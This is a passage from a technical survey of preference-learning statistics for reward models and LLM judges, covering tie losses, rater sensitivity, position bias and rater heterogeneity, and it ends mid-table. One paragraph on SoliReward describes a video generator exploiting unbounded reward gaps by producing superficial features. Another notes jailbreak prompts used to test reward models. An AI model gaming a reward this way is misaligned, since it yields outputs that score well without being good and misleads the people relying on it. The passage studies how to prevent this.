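Tie losses have also been used to train reward models for generated video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional raters to compare 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, with a tie option for each. They trained a reward model with $\theta = 5$. (One of the paper's two printed win formulas has $\theta$ on the wrong term.) On held-out pairs, the plain Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs large reward gaps, while the tie model gave tied pairs gaps near zero and kept the gaps for decided pairs large.

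In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same loss and constant, and compared this loss with the plain one on two benchmarks. With ties included, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.2% on one benchmark and from 56.4% to 59.9% on the other. With ties excluded, it rose by 0.7 and 1.7 points. Raters scored each video from 1 to 3 on three qualities, and a pair counted as a tie if the videos' weighted totals differed by at most one point. If visual quality had a weight of 1 and the other two qualities had weights of 2, a one-point difference in visual quality alone made a tie, but a one-point difference in motion alone did not.

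The strongest case for ties comes from a model that uses the half-win loss. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked raters only whether each video passed or failed. They then treated a passing video paired with a failing one as a win, and two passing videos as a tie. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed, at 78.3% with ties and 77.6% without. But when they trained a video generator with each reward model, the reward model trained on ties gave better results on outside measures, raising a motion-quality score from 0.17 to 0.33. Their explanation is that ties narrow the reward gaps between good videos. Plain Bradley–Terry training puts no limit on those gaps, so a few videos with some superficial feature can earn huge rewards, and the generator learns to produce that feature.

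They did not treat two failing videos as tied, because one failure can be much worse than another. They also paired videos from different prompts, so their data link rewards across prompts.

*EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, includes some tied pairs in its training data twice, with each image winning once. It does this when one image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. If the loss uses a single overall score, this is the same as counting the tie as half a win for each image and giving the pair double weight. The second copy adds information only if the model scores the two qualities separately.

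*RENEW* (2026) compared counting ties as half-wins with discarding them when training models to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles. The differences were small, and neither method was always better.

### Is a fixed tie constant justified?

The Rao–Kupper constants in these studies imply that their raters differ greatly in how readily they declare ties. Chen and colleagues also assumed in Davidson's model that equally good responses tie half the time.

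| Use | $\theta$ | Ties between equal responses | Source of tied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for translation and summaries | 3 | 50% | Closest automatic scores or reward gaps |
| DPO on Anthropic's data | 5 | 67% | Language models asked if responses are equal |
| TODO, main experiments | 1.65 | 24% | Equal GPT-4 scores |
| Video, 2025 | 5 | 67% | Human verdicts |
| Video, 2026 | 5 | 67% | Human ratings within one point |

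The 67% figure is hard to reconcile with data in which a language model found ties in at most 2% of pairs, but it is more plausible for the 2025 video data. On the accompanying benchmark, several weak reward models scored about 47% on visual quality and 59% on motion, probably by labeling every pair a tie. Those scores are therefore likely the shares of ties. If so, the two qualities also need different constants.

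In DPO, the constant also affects stability. Guo and colleagues found that training usually diverged with a threshold of 1.2, although Chen and colleagues used 1.1 without trouble. The difference may be due to $\beta$. With TODO's $\beta$ of 0.01, the log-ratio between two responses has to change by 120 to reach a gap of 1.2. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it has to change by only 11 to reach 1.1.

Estimating the constant $\theta$ from human verdicts would be better. Fitting it on the training pairs is risky, because a network that can fit every pair can always raise the likelihood by increasing $\theta$ and the score gaps in decided pairs together. A developer could instead choose the $\theta$ with the lowest log loss on held-out pairs, separately for each type of prompt or quality if there are enough ties.

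### Using the strength of a preference

Many raters can also answer "slightly better" or "much better". An ordinal loss extends the Rao–Kupper model to these answers by adding thresholds. If "slightly better" covers impressions between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, its probability is $\sigma(d - \eta_1) - \sigma(d - \eta_2)$, and the slope of its logarithm is

$$1 - \sigma(d - \eta_1) - \sigma(d - \eta_2)$$

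This is zero halfway between the thresholds. With thresholds of 1 and 3, a "slightly better" label moves the gap towards 2. A tie uses the same formula with thresholds of $-\eta$ and $\eta$, so it moves the gap towards 0. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so it always widens the gap.

Margin losses, such as DPO with an offset (ODPO), are simpler. ODPO uses $-\log \sigma(d - m)$, where the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. This loss pushes harder to widen the reward gap $d$ for "much better" than for "slightly better", but it never shrinks a gap that is too large for a slight preference, and it has no term for ties. On UltraFeedback pairs without ties, Guo and colleagues found similar test accuracy for DPO (76.4%), ODPO (76.8%) and TODO (77.2%).

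Both kinds of loss need someone to record how strong each preference is, and raters may use words like "slightly" and "much" differently. ResponseRank instead infers strength from indirect signs, such as how quickly a rater answered or how much raters agreed. It uses these signs only to rank comparisons within groups of similar ones, so a rater who is slow on every pair does not appear to have weak preferences.

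## Raters who differ in how consistently they judge

Careless raters make a Bradley–Terry fit understate the gaps between items. If each vote is labeled with its rater, an analyst can estimate how reliable each rater is and give the more reliable ones more weight. Researchers describe unreliability either as a share of bad votes or as a weak response to differences in quality, and the two descriptions lead to different models.

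### Bad votes or a shallow slope

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed the best-known model of bad votes, Crowd-BT. With probability $h_k$, rater $k$ reports the preference that the Bradley–Terry formula generates, and otherwise the rater reports the opposite:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i) = h_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1 - h_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

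A rater with $h_k = 0.5$ chooses at random, and one with a lower value tends to pick the worse item. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a milder version in which the rater judges properly with probability $q_k$ and otherwise guesses. When $h_k$ is at least 0.5, the two models are equivalent, with $q_k = 2h_k - 1$. For example, reversing 10% of votes has the same effect as guessing on 20% of them.

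Several recent models of LLM judges instead multiply the score gap by a rater sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

A rater with $\gamma_k = 0$ chooses at random, while a rater with a high $\gamma_k$ usually chooses the higher-scoring item even when the gap is small. In Thurstone's terms, some raters' impressions fluctuate more than others', and doubling the standard deviation of a rater's impressions halves $\gamma_k$.

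*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents both descriptions as models of a paid annotator's effort. The table gives the better item's chance of winning under each model.

| Score gap | Careful rater | Guesses on half the pairs ($q_k = 0.5$) | Half the sensitivity ($\gamma_k = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
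| 2 | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| 8 | 100% | 75% | 98% |

The two kinds of unreliable rater look alike on close pairs, but on lopsided pairs the guesser still gets a quarter wrong, while the insensitive rater gets nearly all of them right. The golden questions in the paper's title are test items for checking annotators. The paper's theory implies that these items should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. Raters' answers to them would also show which of the two models fits better.

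In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prefer the slope for LLM judges. They argue that these judges rarely act adversarially but vary in how well they detect small differences.

### How the fit weights raters

Maximum likelihood estimates the scores and the sensitivities together. In a plain Bradley–Terry fit, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. With sensitivities, the two are equal once each vote is weighted by its rater's $\gamma_k$, so less sensitive raters affect the scores less. On a close pair, the information a vote gives about the score gap is proportional to $\gamma_k^2$, so a rater with half the sensitivity must cast four times as many votes to give the same precision.

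The correct judgments are unknown, so raters can be compared only with the scores estimated from all the raters' judgments together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *am-ELO* that if two annotators label the same pairs, the one with the higher fitted sensitivity agrees more closely with the overall ranking. "Reliability" in these models therefore means agreement with a weighted consensus.

Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity changes no prediction, so the votes determine only the ratios between sensitivities. Xu and colleagues fix the scale by setting the geometric mean of the sensitivities to one. The am-ELO method makes the sensitivities sum to one, and *OSCAR* sets one reference judge's sensitivity to one. Because scores from these fits are in different units, *OSCAR* reports $\sigma(\bar\gamma(s_i - s_j))$, the chance that a judge of average sensitivity $\bar\gamma$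 prefers $i$, which does not depend on how the scale is fixed.

If the model allows negative sensitivities, the direction of the scale also needs fixing, because flipping the sign of every score and every sensitivity leaves the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues ran their method without any constraint from five random starting points. Judging by the consistency of the results, two runs ranked the models one way and three in exactly the reverse order. Requiring the sensitivities to sum to a positive number fixes the direction, provided most annotators vote sensibly.

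### What priors add

A rater who always picked the higher-scoring item may have no finite best-fitting $\gamma_k$, and a rater with only three votes can pick the higher-scoring item every time, or the lower-scoring one every time, by chance. Bayesian versions address both problems with prior distributions that pull unusual estimates towards typical values.

Aczel and colleagues chose priors that make the calculation simple: a Beta distribution for $q_k$ and a Gamma distribution for each item's strength $e^{s_i}$. Their algorithm, an example of expectation–maximisation, alternates between two steps. It first works out the probability that each vote was a real judgement rather than a guess:

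$$w = \frac{q_k\, p}{q_k\, p + (1 - q_k)/2}$$

where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the verdict that the rater gave. Suppose $q_k = 0.8$. If the rater chose an item with a 90% chance of winning, $w$ is 0.88, and if they chose its opponent, $w$ is 0.44. The algorithm then updates $q_k$ to the average weight of the rater's votes, adjusted by the prior, and updates the items' strengths after counting each vote $w$ times.

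A Beta(9, 3) prior has the same effect as ten earlier votes, eight of them real judgements. If a new rater has cast only two votes, both against 90% favourites, the update lowers $q_k$ from 0.8 to 0.74. Without the prior, it would lower $q_k$ to 0.44. With 200 such votes instead of two, the update gives 0.46 even with the prior, so the prior hardly matters.

Each round has an exact formula and never lowers the posterior probability, so the algorithm needs no step-size tuning, though it can stop at a local maximum. Aczel and colleagues report that, when raters are noisy, the method's rankings are more robust than those from ordinary Bradley–Terry fits. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rankings based on such models.

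### Human voters

Rater-level models need many votes per rater, which public leaderboards rarely have. Liu and colleagues used 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 13,000 internet addresses, about 2.5 per address. Keeping only voters with at least 50 votes left them with 42 voters and 4,321 votes.

On those votes, adding sensitivities to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit lowered the mean squared prediction error from 0.1234 to 0.1208. It also raised the chance that the model ranks a random win above a random loss from 75.0% to 75.8%. Both gains are about as large as the uncertainty reported for each figure, so they are at most weak evidence of an improvement.

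The team also corrupted the votes of up to half the annotators by reversing them, turning them into ties, changing them at random, or mixing these changes. Turning all the corrupted votes into ties hardly affected any ranking method. In the other tests, am-ELO's rankings were 30% as inconsistent as those from the other methods. am-ELO gave nearly all the corrupted annotators negative sensitivities, so a threshold near zero detected them well.

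This overstates how easy it is to catch careless voters. The "random" corruption turned every win into a tie or a loss, so it was a weaker form of reversal. Someone who truly clicks at random would get a sensitivity near zero, which is harder to distinguish from that of an honest voter with poor discernment.

### LLM judges

LLM judges can each give thousands of verdicts, so their sensitivities are much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues collected verdicts from up to 20 judges on MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, and from 18 judges on a new set of answers by 45 models. In one pool of eight judges, the fitted sensitivities ranged from 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo to 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so a Kimi verdict counted 76 times as much as a DeepSeek verdict.

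Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation between the Chatbot Arena ranking and the one from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the team calls a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and claude-v1 scored 0.725, with intervals of about ±0.21, so the two are statistically tied.

In another test, six of the eight judges were weak. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from a weighted fit to all the data, which favours the weighted method.

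The team's simulations provide stronger evidence for the weighted model. When judges differed in sensitivity, the plain model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as votes accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. The weighted model's intervals continued to contain the true scores close to 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also cite narrower intervals on real data as evidence of efficiency, which does not follow. On Chatbot Arena, the weighted intervals were 5% narrower on average, but the range of scores was 32% narrower because the two fits use different units. The weighted intervals were therefore wider relative to the range of scores.

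### How position bias imitates insensitivity

Xu and colleagues describe the DeepSeek judge's verdicts as close to random noise. But *OSCAR* found in the same team's data that when the judge saw two answers in both orders, it chose whichever came first more than 99% of the time. Among the eight judges in the pool, the more unevenly a judge chose between the two positions, the lower its published sensitivity tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.98).

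Showing each pair in both orders does not remove the problem. Suppose a judge has sensitivity $\gamma$ and order effect $b$. An answer better by $x$ wins with probability $\sigma(\gamma x + b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(\gamma x - b)$ when it comes second. Its average win rate is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\gamma x + b) + \sigma(\gamma x - b)\big]$$

For equally good answers, $m(0) = \tfrac12$, so the judge appears unbiased. But near $x = 0$, $m$ rises with $x$ at the rate $\gamma\,\sigma(b)(1 - \sigma(b))$, whereas an unbiased judge's win rate rises at $\gamma/4$. The first rate is $4\,\sigma(b)(1 - \sigma(b))$ times the second.

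Let $D = 2\sigma(b) - 1$, which is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. Then $\sigma(b) = (1 + D)/2$, and the ratio becomes

$$(1 + D)(1 - D) = 1 - D^2$$

A fit that omits the order effect therefore estimates a sensitivity of about $\gamma(1 - D^2)$ when most pairs are close in quality.

| First answer wins an equal pair | $D$ | Share of sensitivity left |
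|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time keeps only 36% of its sensitivity to quality, because position mostly determines its verdict. A mild position bias reduces sensitivity only slightly.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the order effect cancels between the two orders, because that result concerns log-odds. For the 90% judge with $\gamma = 1$, an answer better by 0.5 wins 94% of the time when first and 15% when second. The log-odds, 2.7 and −1.7, average to the correct 0.5, but the average win rate of 55% corresponds to log-odds of only 0.18. The usual "swap and average" procedure averages the verdicts, so it gives the smaller figure. Averaging log-odds is rarely practical, since one verdict in each order is far too few to estimate them,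 but a model with a position term achieves the same thing.

Unbalanced orders can reduce sensitivity further. With $\gamma = b = 1$, the formula predicts that a balanced design would leave a sensitivity of about 0.79. *OSCAR* calculated that 0.53 would be left if the better answer came first only 40% of the time.

### Testing the formula on real judges

*OSCAR* tests this on the 65,208 usable judgements in the four datasets that Xu and colleagues released. For the 45-model set, it estimates scores and position effects on 594 questions, and each judge's sensitivity, with and without the position effect, on 198 others.

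| Judge | $D$ | Sensitivity without position | Sensitivity with position | Ratio | Predicted $1 - D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

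The ratio was positive and finite for 15 of the 18 judges, and 14 of these had higher sensitivity once the model included position. The observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. This overstates the agreement, partly because most judges had ratios near one, so a few strongly biased judges produce most of the correlation, and partly because the same estimate of each judge's position effect enters both the adjusted sensitivity and the prediction. Still, the strongly biased judges lost roughly as much sensitivity as the formula predicts. Averaging the two orders left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity.

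The correction does not raise every judge's estimated sensitivity. The DeepSeek judge's was 0.10 when the model omitted the position effect and zero when it included it. A judge that nearly always picks the first answer gives almost no information about quality, so Xu and colleagues were right to give this one little weight, even if noise was the wrong explanation.

On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive of 20 judges when the model left out position and 15th when the model included it. On three of the four datasets, including position would also have changed which judges were removed by dropping the three least sensitive.

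### Which terms improve prediction

*OSCAR* compares seven models by held-out log loss, fitting each on two thirds of the prompts and testing it on the rest. All the terms vary by judge, and ties count as half-wins in the scoring.

| Terms in the model | 45-model set | UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.6232 | 0.6089 | 0.5206 | 0.6147 |
| Sensitivity, length | 0.6223 | 0.6054 | 0.5187 | 0.6086 |
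| Sensitivity, family | 0.6233 | 0.6087 | 0.5202 | 0.6123 |
| Sensitivity, position | 0.4818 | 0.5045 | 0.4366 | 0.5286 |
| Position, length, family | 0.4877 | 0.5054 | 0.4499 | 0.5365 |
| Position, length, family, Davidson ties | 0.4874 | 0.5007 | 0.4416 | 0.5313 |
| Sensitivity, position, length, family | 0.4813 | 0.4998 | 0.4363 | 0.5217 |

Adding position to the sensitivity model lowers log loss by 14% to 23%. The test is demanding on the 45-model set because each question has a different pair of models, so holding out a question also holds out its pair.

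The sensitivities matter much less. Adding them to a model that already has position, length and family terms lowers log loss by 0.006 to 0.015, a small but statistically clear gain on every dataset. Once the model has sensitivity and position, the length and family terms give a clear improvement only on Chatbot Arena. On UltraFeedback, Davidson's tie model without sensitivities comes within 0.001 of the full model's log loss, so part of the gain from sensitivities there may come from modeling ties better. The comparison does not include a model with both Davidson ties and sensitivities.

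Adding the position term to the sensitivity-only fit also swapped the top two models in the MT-Bench ranking, putting GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1. The order of all six models then matched the order in a fit to 1,689 human votes. The scores adjusted for position also predicted held-out human votes more accurately, with log loss falling from 0.5687 to 0.5604, which is better evidence for the position term than a single swap. Adding length and family terms brought no further gain.

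### Intervals clustered by prompt

When twenty judges compare the same two answers, their judgments are correlated, because most of them will favour an answer that happens to be unusually good. Standard formulas treat the judgments as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

*OSCAR* handles the dependence by treating each prompt as one unit. It adds up how strongly all the verdicts on a prompt pull each parameter up or down, then measures how much these totals vary between prompts. Verdicts that agree because they share a prompt are therefore not counted as separate confirmations.

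The researchers tested the intervals in simulations with eight models, five biased judges and strong dependence between verdicts on the same prompt. The clustered 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. When the researchers instead assumed that verdicts were independent, the intervals around the same estimates contained it only 83% to 84% of the time, as one would expect if they were about 30% too narrow.

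Clustering the intervals cannot correct for leaving the judges' biases out of the model. When the model included only sensitivities, the clustered intervals had 55% coverage with 1,000 judgements and 36% with 10,000. When the researchers removed the biases from the simulated judges, coverage under the same model reached 96%.

The theory behind these intervals assumes many prompts, and the simulations had at least 200. MT-Bench has 9,706 judgements but only 80 prompts, and the full model has at least 64 parameters when fitted to it, so the clustered intervals for MT-Bench are less trustworthy.

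### What low sensitivity can mean

A low $\gamma_k$ may come from noise, but position bias also produces one, and any other bias that the model omits can too. So can disagreement with the other raters. Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 1 to their own scores for the items, and these scores are as spread out as the consensus scores but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them. If the gaps between scores are small, this rater's fitted sensitivity is about 0.3, the same as for a rater who shares the consensus but is more than three times as noisy.

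Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, modelled eight mental health experts' ratings of possible answers to ambiguous clinical questions. They gave each expert a slope and an offset, but assumed that most of the variation between experts was legitimate, since some clinicians apply stricter criteria than others. In that setting, dropping the experts with low slopes would discard professional opinion. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding annotators whose sensitivity falls below a threshold and rewarding those with high sensitivity, but this could teach annotators to guess what the majority will say.

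High sensitivity is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues assume that judges err independently, but acknowledge that similar judges may share biases. Judges with the same bias agree with each other, pull the scores towards their shared view, and receive high sensitivities for agreeing with those scores. The two most sensitive judges in the pool of eight come from Moonshot AI. The researchers had picked them beforehand as high-quality judges, but it is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of their agreement comes from skill and how much from shared taste.

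Repeating some comparisons helps distinguish noisy raters from those who disagree with the others. A noisy rater will often reverse an earlier verdict on the same pair, while a rater who only has unusual preferences will do so less often. For LLM judges, the repeats should vary the display order and the wording of the instructions, because a judge running without randomness may give the same answer to an identical prompt.

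## Raters who want different things

A sensitivity parameter can describe a careless rater, but not two careful raters with opposite tastes. Suppose raters compare three answers to a question: A is short, B is medium-length and C is long. Half the raters like brevity, and their scores for the answers are 2, 0 and −2. The other half like detail, and their scores are −2, 0 and 2. In the first group, A beats B 88% of the time and C 98% of the time. These preferences are reversed in the second group, so the pooled votes split evenly on every pair, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

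The pooled votes would look the same if every rater were indifferent and tossed a coin. Telling the two populations apart requires data that most preference datasets lack.

| Data | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, pooled votes | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C, pooled votes | 50% | 50% |
| Two raters disagree about A and B | 50% | 50% |
| One rater, asked twice, gives different verdicts on A and B | 50% | 21% |
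| First choice among A, B and C | 33% / 33% / 33% | 44% / 12% / 44% |

As with random clickers, held-out log loss does not reveal the problem. When raters compare A with B, no model without information about the rater can average below 0.693, but a model given each rater's group would average 0.365.

### What a pooled fit averages

Groups are rarely so evenly matched, and when they aren't, a pooled fit favours some raters over others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. The Borda count depends much more on how many raters prefer an item than on how strongly they prefer it. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from users' votes whether to mention the Pell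 Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot mentions the grant less, and the few who need it lose a great deal.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, and two equal groups of raters. One group's rewards for A, B and C are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average. The pooled fit also ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the data, but at 4% it ranks A first, even with unlimited data. With several groups, pooled votes can form a cycle.

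In another of their examples, the pooled fit ranks a medium-length summary first, although no group strongly likes it. The summary leads by only 0.013 in log-odds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was an early attempt to detect such disagreement from anonymous votes. Their reward model gives each response a mean and a variance, which amounts to Thurstone's model with a different variance for each item. They tested it on Anthropic data that included some comparisons about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

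They then scored each response by a low quantile of its distribution, which penalises contested responses. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards). The two versions of the new method did so on 20% and 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method can flag a contested response but does not identify who disagrees. It would also miss the opposed groups in the three-answer example, because distributions with equal means fit those votes whatever their variances.

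### What separate comparisons cannot identify

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that no analysis of such votes can recover the groups. The paper describes each answer by a list of features, $\psi$, such as its length and accuracy, and each rater by a list of weights, $\beta$, so that the rater's reward is $\beta \cdot \psi$. One comparison from each rater does not determine how the weights are distributed, even with infinitely many raters. For example, if half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, the votes on every pair split evenly, whatever $\beta$ is.

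Uneven splits have the same problem, because raters with opposite weights cancel out. If 60% of raters have weights $\beta$ and 40% have $-\beta$, the votes are the same as if 20% had weights $\beta$ and 80% were indifferent.

Asking each rater to choose among three answers can solve this. In the example, B is everyone's second choice, so it gets only 12% of first choices. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, under which one such choice per rater identifies the whole distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

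- The moments of the distribution are finite and do not grow too quickly (the Carleman condition). Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
- The answers' features vary over an open region that includes zero, so that raters face many different trade-offs.
- Raters' weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- Each rater chooses from at least three answers.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula extended to several items. If people neglect the middle option for some other reason, their choices will look like disagreement between raters. The features matter too, since Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) found in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that, for items without measured features, even varied sets of options only partially identify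 the distribution of preferences.

Repeated judgements by the same rater are another solution. With enough varied comparisons, an analyst can estimate one rater's weights directly, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Asking a rater about the same pair twice gives less information, but enough to measure lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code verdicts as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance between raters in their average verdict. They show that

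$$P(\text{two raters disagree}) - P(\text{one rater disagrees with themself}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the example, the difference for A and B is 50% − 21% = 29 percentage points, so $\tau$ is 0.58. If everyone is indifferent, $\tau$ is zero.

This works only if a rater's two verdicts are linked only by the rater's lasting taste. A rater who remembers the first verdict, or who always picks the answer on the left, will seem to have a firm opinion. Swapping the order of the answers and putting other questions between the repeats both help.

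Saravanan and colleagues also let raters abstain, which shows how many have no preference. They suggest asking for more information when many raters abstain, personalising when $\tau$ is high, and otherwise treating disagreement as noise. Analysts cannot make this decision from anonymous forced choices. The team tested the rule only on simulated data. Its worst-case guarantee requires about 15,000 pairs of repeated verdicts to be 95% sure of the right decision on one question when both quantities are 0.1 from their thresholds. In practice, analysts would have to estimate disagreement across many similar questions.

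Analysts can also use information about the raters, such as age or country, to fit separate scores for each recorded group. But this reveals only disagreement between those groups, and two people of the same age and country may still want different things.

### Mixtures: a few types of rater

A mixture model assumes that there are $K$ types of rater, each with its own Bradley–Terry rewards $r_k$ and its own share of the population $\eta_k$. If the votes carry rater labels, the probability of all of one rater's votes is

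$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(y_w^j) - r_k(y_l^j)\big)$$

where $y_w^j$ and $y_l^j$ are the chosen and rejected answers in that rater's $j$-th comparison. The product keeps each rater in one type throughout. The usual fitting method is again expectation–maximisation, which here alternates between calculating the probability that each rater belongs to each type and refitting each type's rewards with every vote weighted by that probability. If a rater in the three-answer example picks A over B once, the probability that they belong to the group that likes brevity is 88%. After three such choices in a row, it is 99.8%.

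Chidambaram and colleagues used this procedure to train a separate language model for each type with DPO. They simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each rater. For the two opposed types, the best of the resulting models predicted 52% and 55% of preferences when raters chose between two phrases, and 58% for both types when they chose among three. Models trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77%. Choosing among three helped, as the theory predicts, but closed only a small part of the gap to these models.

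They also simulated raters from four countries, each answering 32 survey questions. The mixture's average accuracy was 73.5%, barely above the 73.0% of ordinary DPO.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the shares depend on the prompt. It adds several reward outputs ("heads") to a frozen reward model and trains a small network, the router, to weight the heads for each prompt. A second stage adjusts the router using about 50 examples per attribute, each with a description of what the user wants, and gives more weight to heads that better predict the choices in those examples. The "groups" in the main tests are attributes such as correctness, verbosity and humour, rather than groups of people.

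| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The gain on RPR is large when the models train on RPR itself, where different attributes often favour different answers. It shrinks to one percentage point when they train on the much larger general dataset. MiCRo also received descriptions of what the user wanted, which the single reward model did not, so these figures do not show how much the mixture itself contributed.

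Shen and colleagues prove that when groups of raters have different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. A mixture of such models can avoid that error only if it has information that indicates which group's preferences apply, such as the rater's identity or a description of the user's wishes.

### Random effects: every rater is a little different

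A random-effects model gives each rater $k$ their own weights, drawn from a common distribution such as $\beta_k \sim N(\bar\beta, \Sigma)$, instead of grouping raters into types. The fit estimates the mean and spread of this distribution from all the raters. The distribution also acts as a prior, which pulls the estimated weights of raters with few votes towards the mean. A simpler version lets only the strength of preferences vary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, MixDPO, which averages predictions over a learned distribution of sensitivities.

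Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this kind of shrinkage to ratings from 0 to 100. Each rater $j$ has a slope $\alpha_j$ and an offset $\beta_j$ (here a single number) that convert a shared reward into that rater's scores:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

PEBS estimates both by ordinary regression and then pulls them towards the group's values. For the slope,

$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\, \hat\alpha_j + (1 - \omega_j)\,\bar\alpha, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau_\alpha^2}{\tau_\alpha^2 + V_j}$$

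where $\tau_\alpha^2$ is the variance of the true slopes between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the group mean $\bar\alpha$.

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries rating chatbot answers. The typical error in predicting a held-out rating was 25.5 points with one calibration for everyone, 23.7 with a separate regression for each rater and 23.3 with PEBS. Most of the gain came from fitting each rater separately. Shrinkage mattered more when raters had given few ratings. PEBS beat the shared calibration with five ratings per rater, while separate regressions needed 20 to match that calibration. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

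Demographic information would not have been a good substitute. Of six traits, only gender had a statistically significant link to raters' calibration, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets.

PEBS corrects for differences in how raters use the scale, not in what they want. If a rater's slope is positive, the correction cannot change the order of the answers, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.5% improvement, but offsets cancel when one rater compares two answers, so paired-comparison models should benefit less. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, the improvement was only 0.5%, although Raj's formula predicted 18%.

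### A consensus and a few directions of disagreement

Low-rank models fall between a few types and a separate set of weights for everyone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give judge $k$ the log-odds

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i - \mu_j) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} U_{k\ell}\,(V_{i\ell} - V_{j\ell})$$

of preferring item $i$ to item $j$. The first part is the sensitivity model, with consensus scores $\mu$. The second adds $r$ directions of disagreement. $V_{i\ell}$ is item $i$'s position along direction $\ell$, and $U_{k\ell}$ measures how far judge $k$ leans that way.

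Their example has three answers to a coding question, one expert judge and two generalists.

| Answer | Consensus score | Expert's score | Each generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but terse | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
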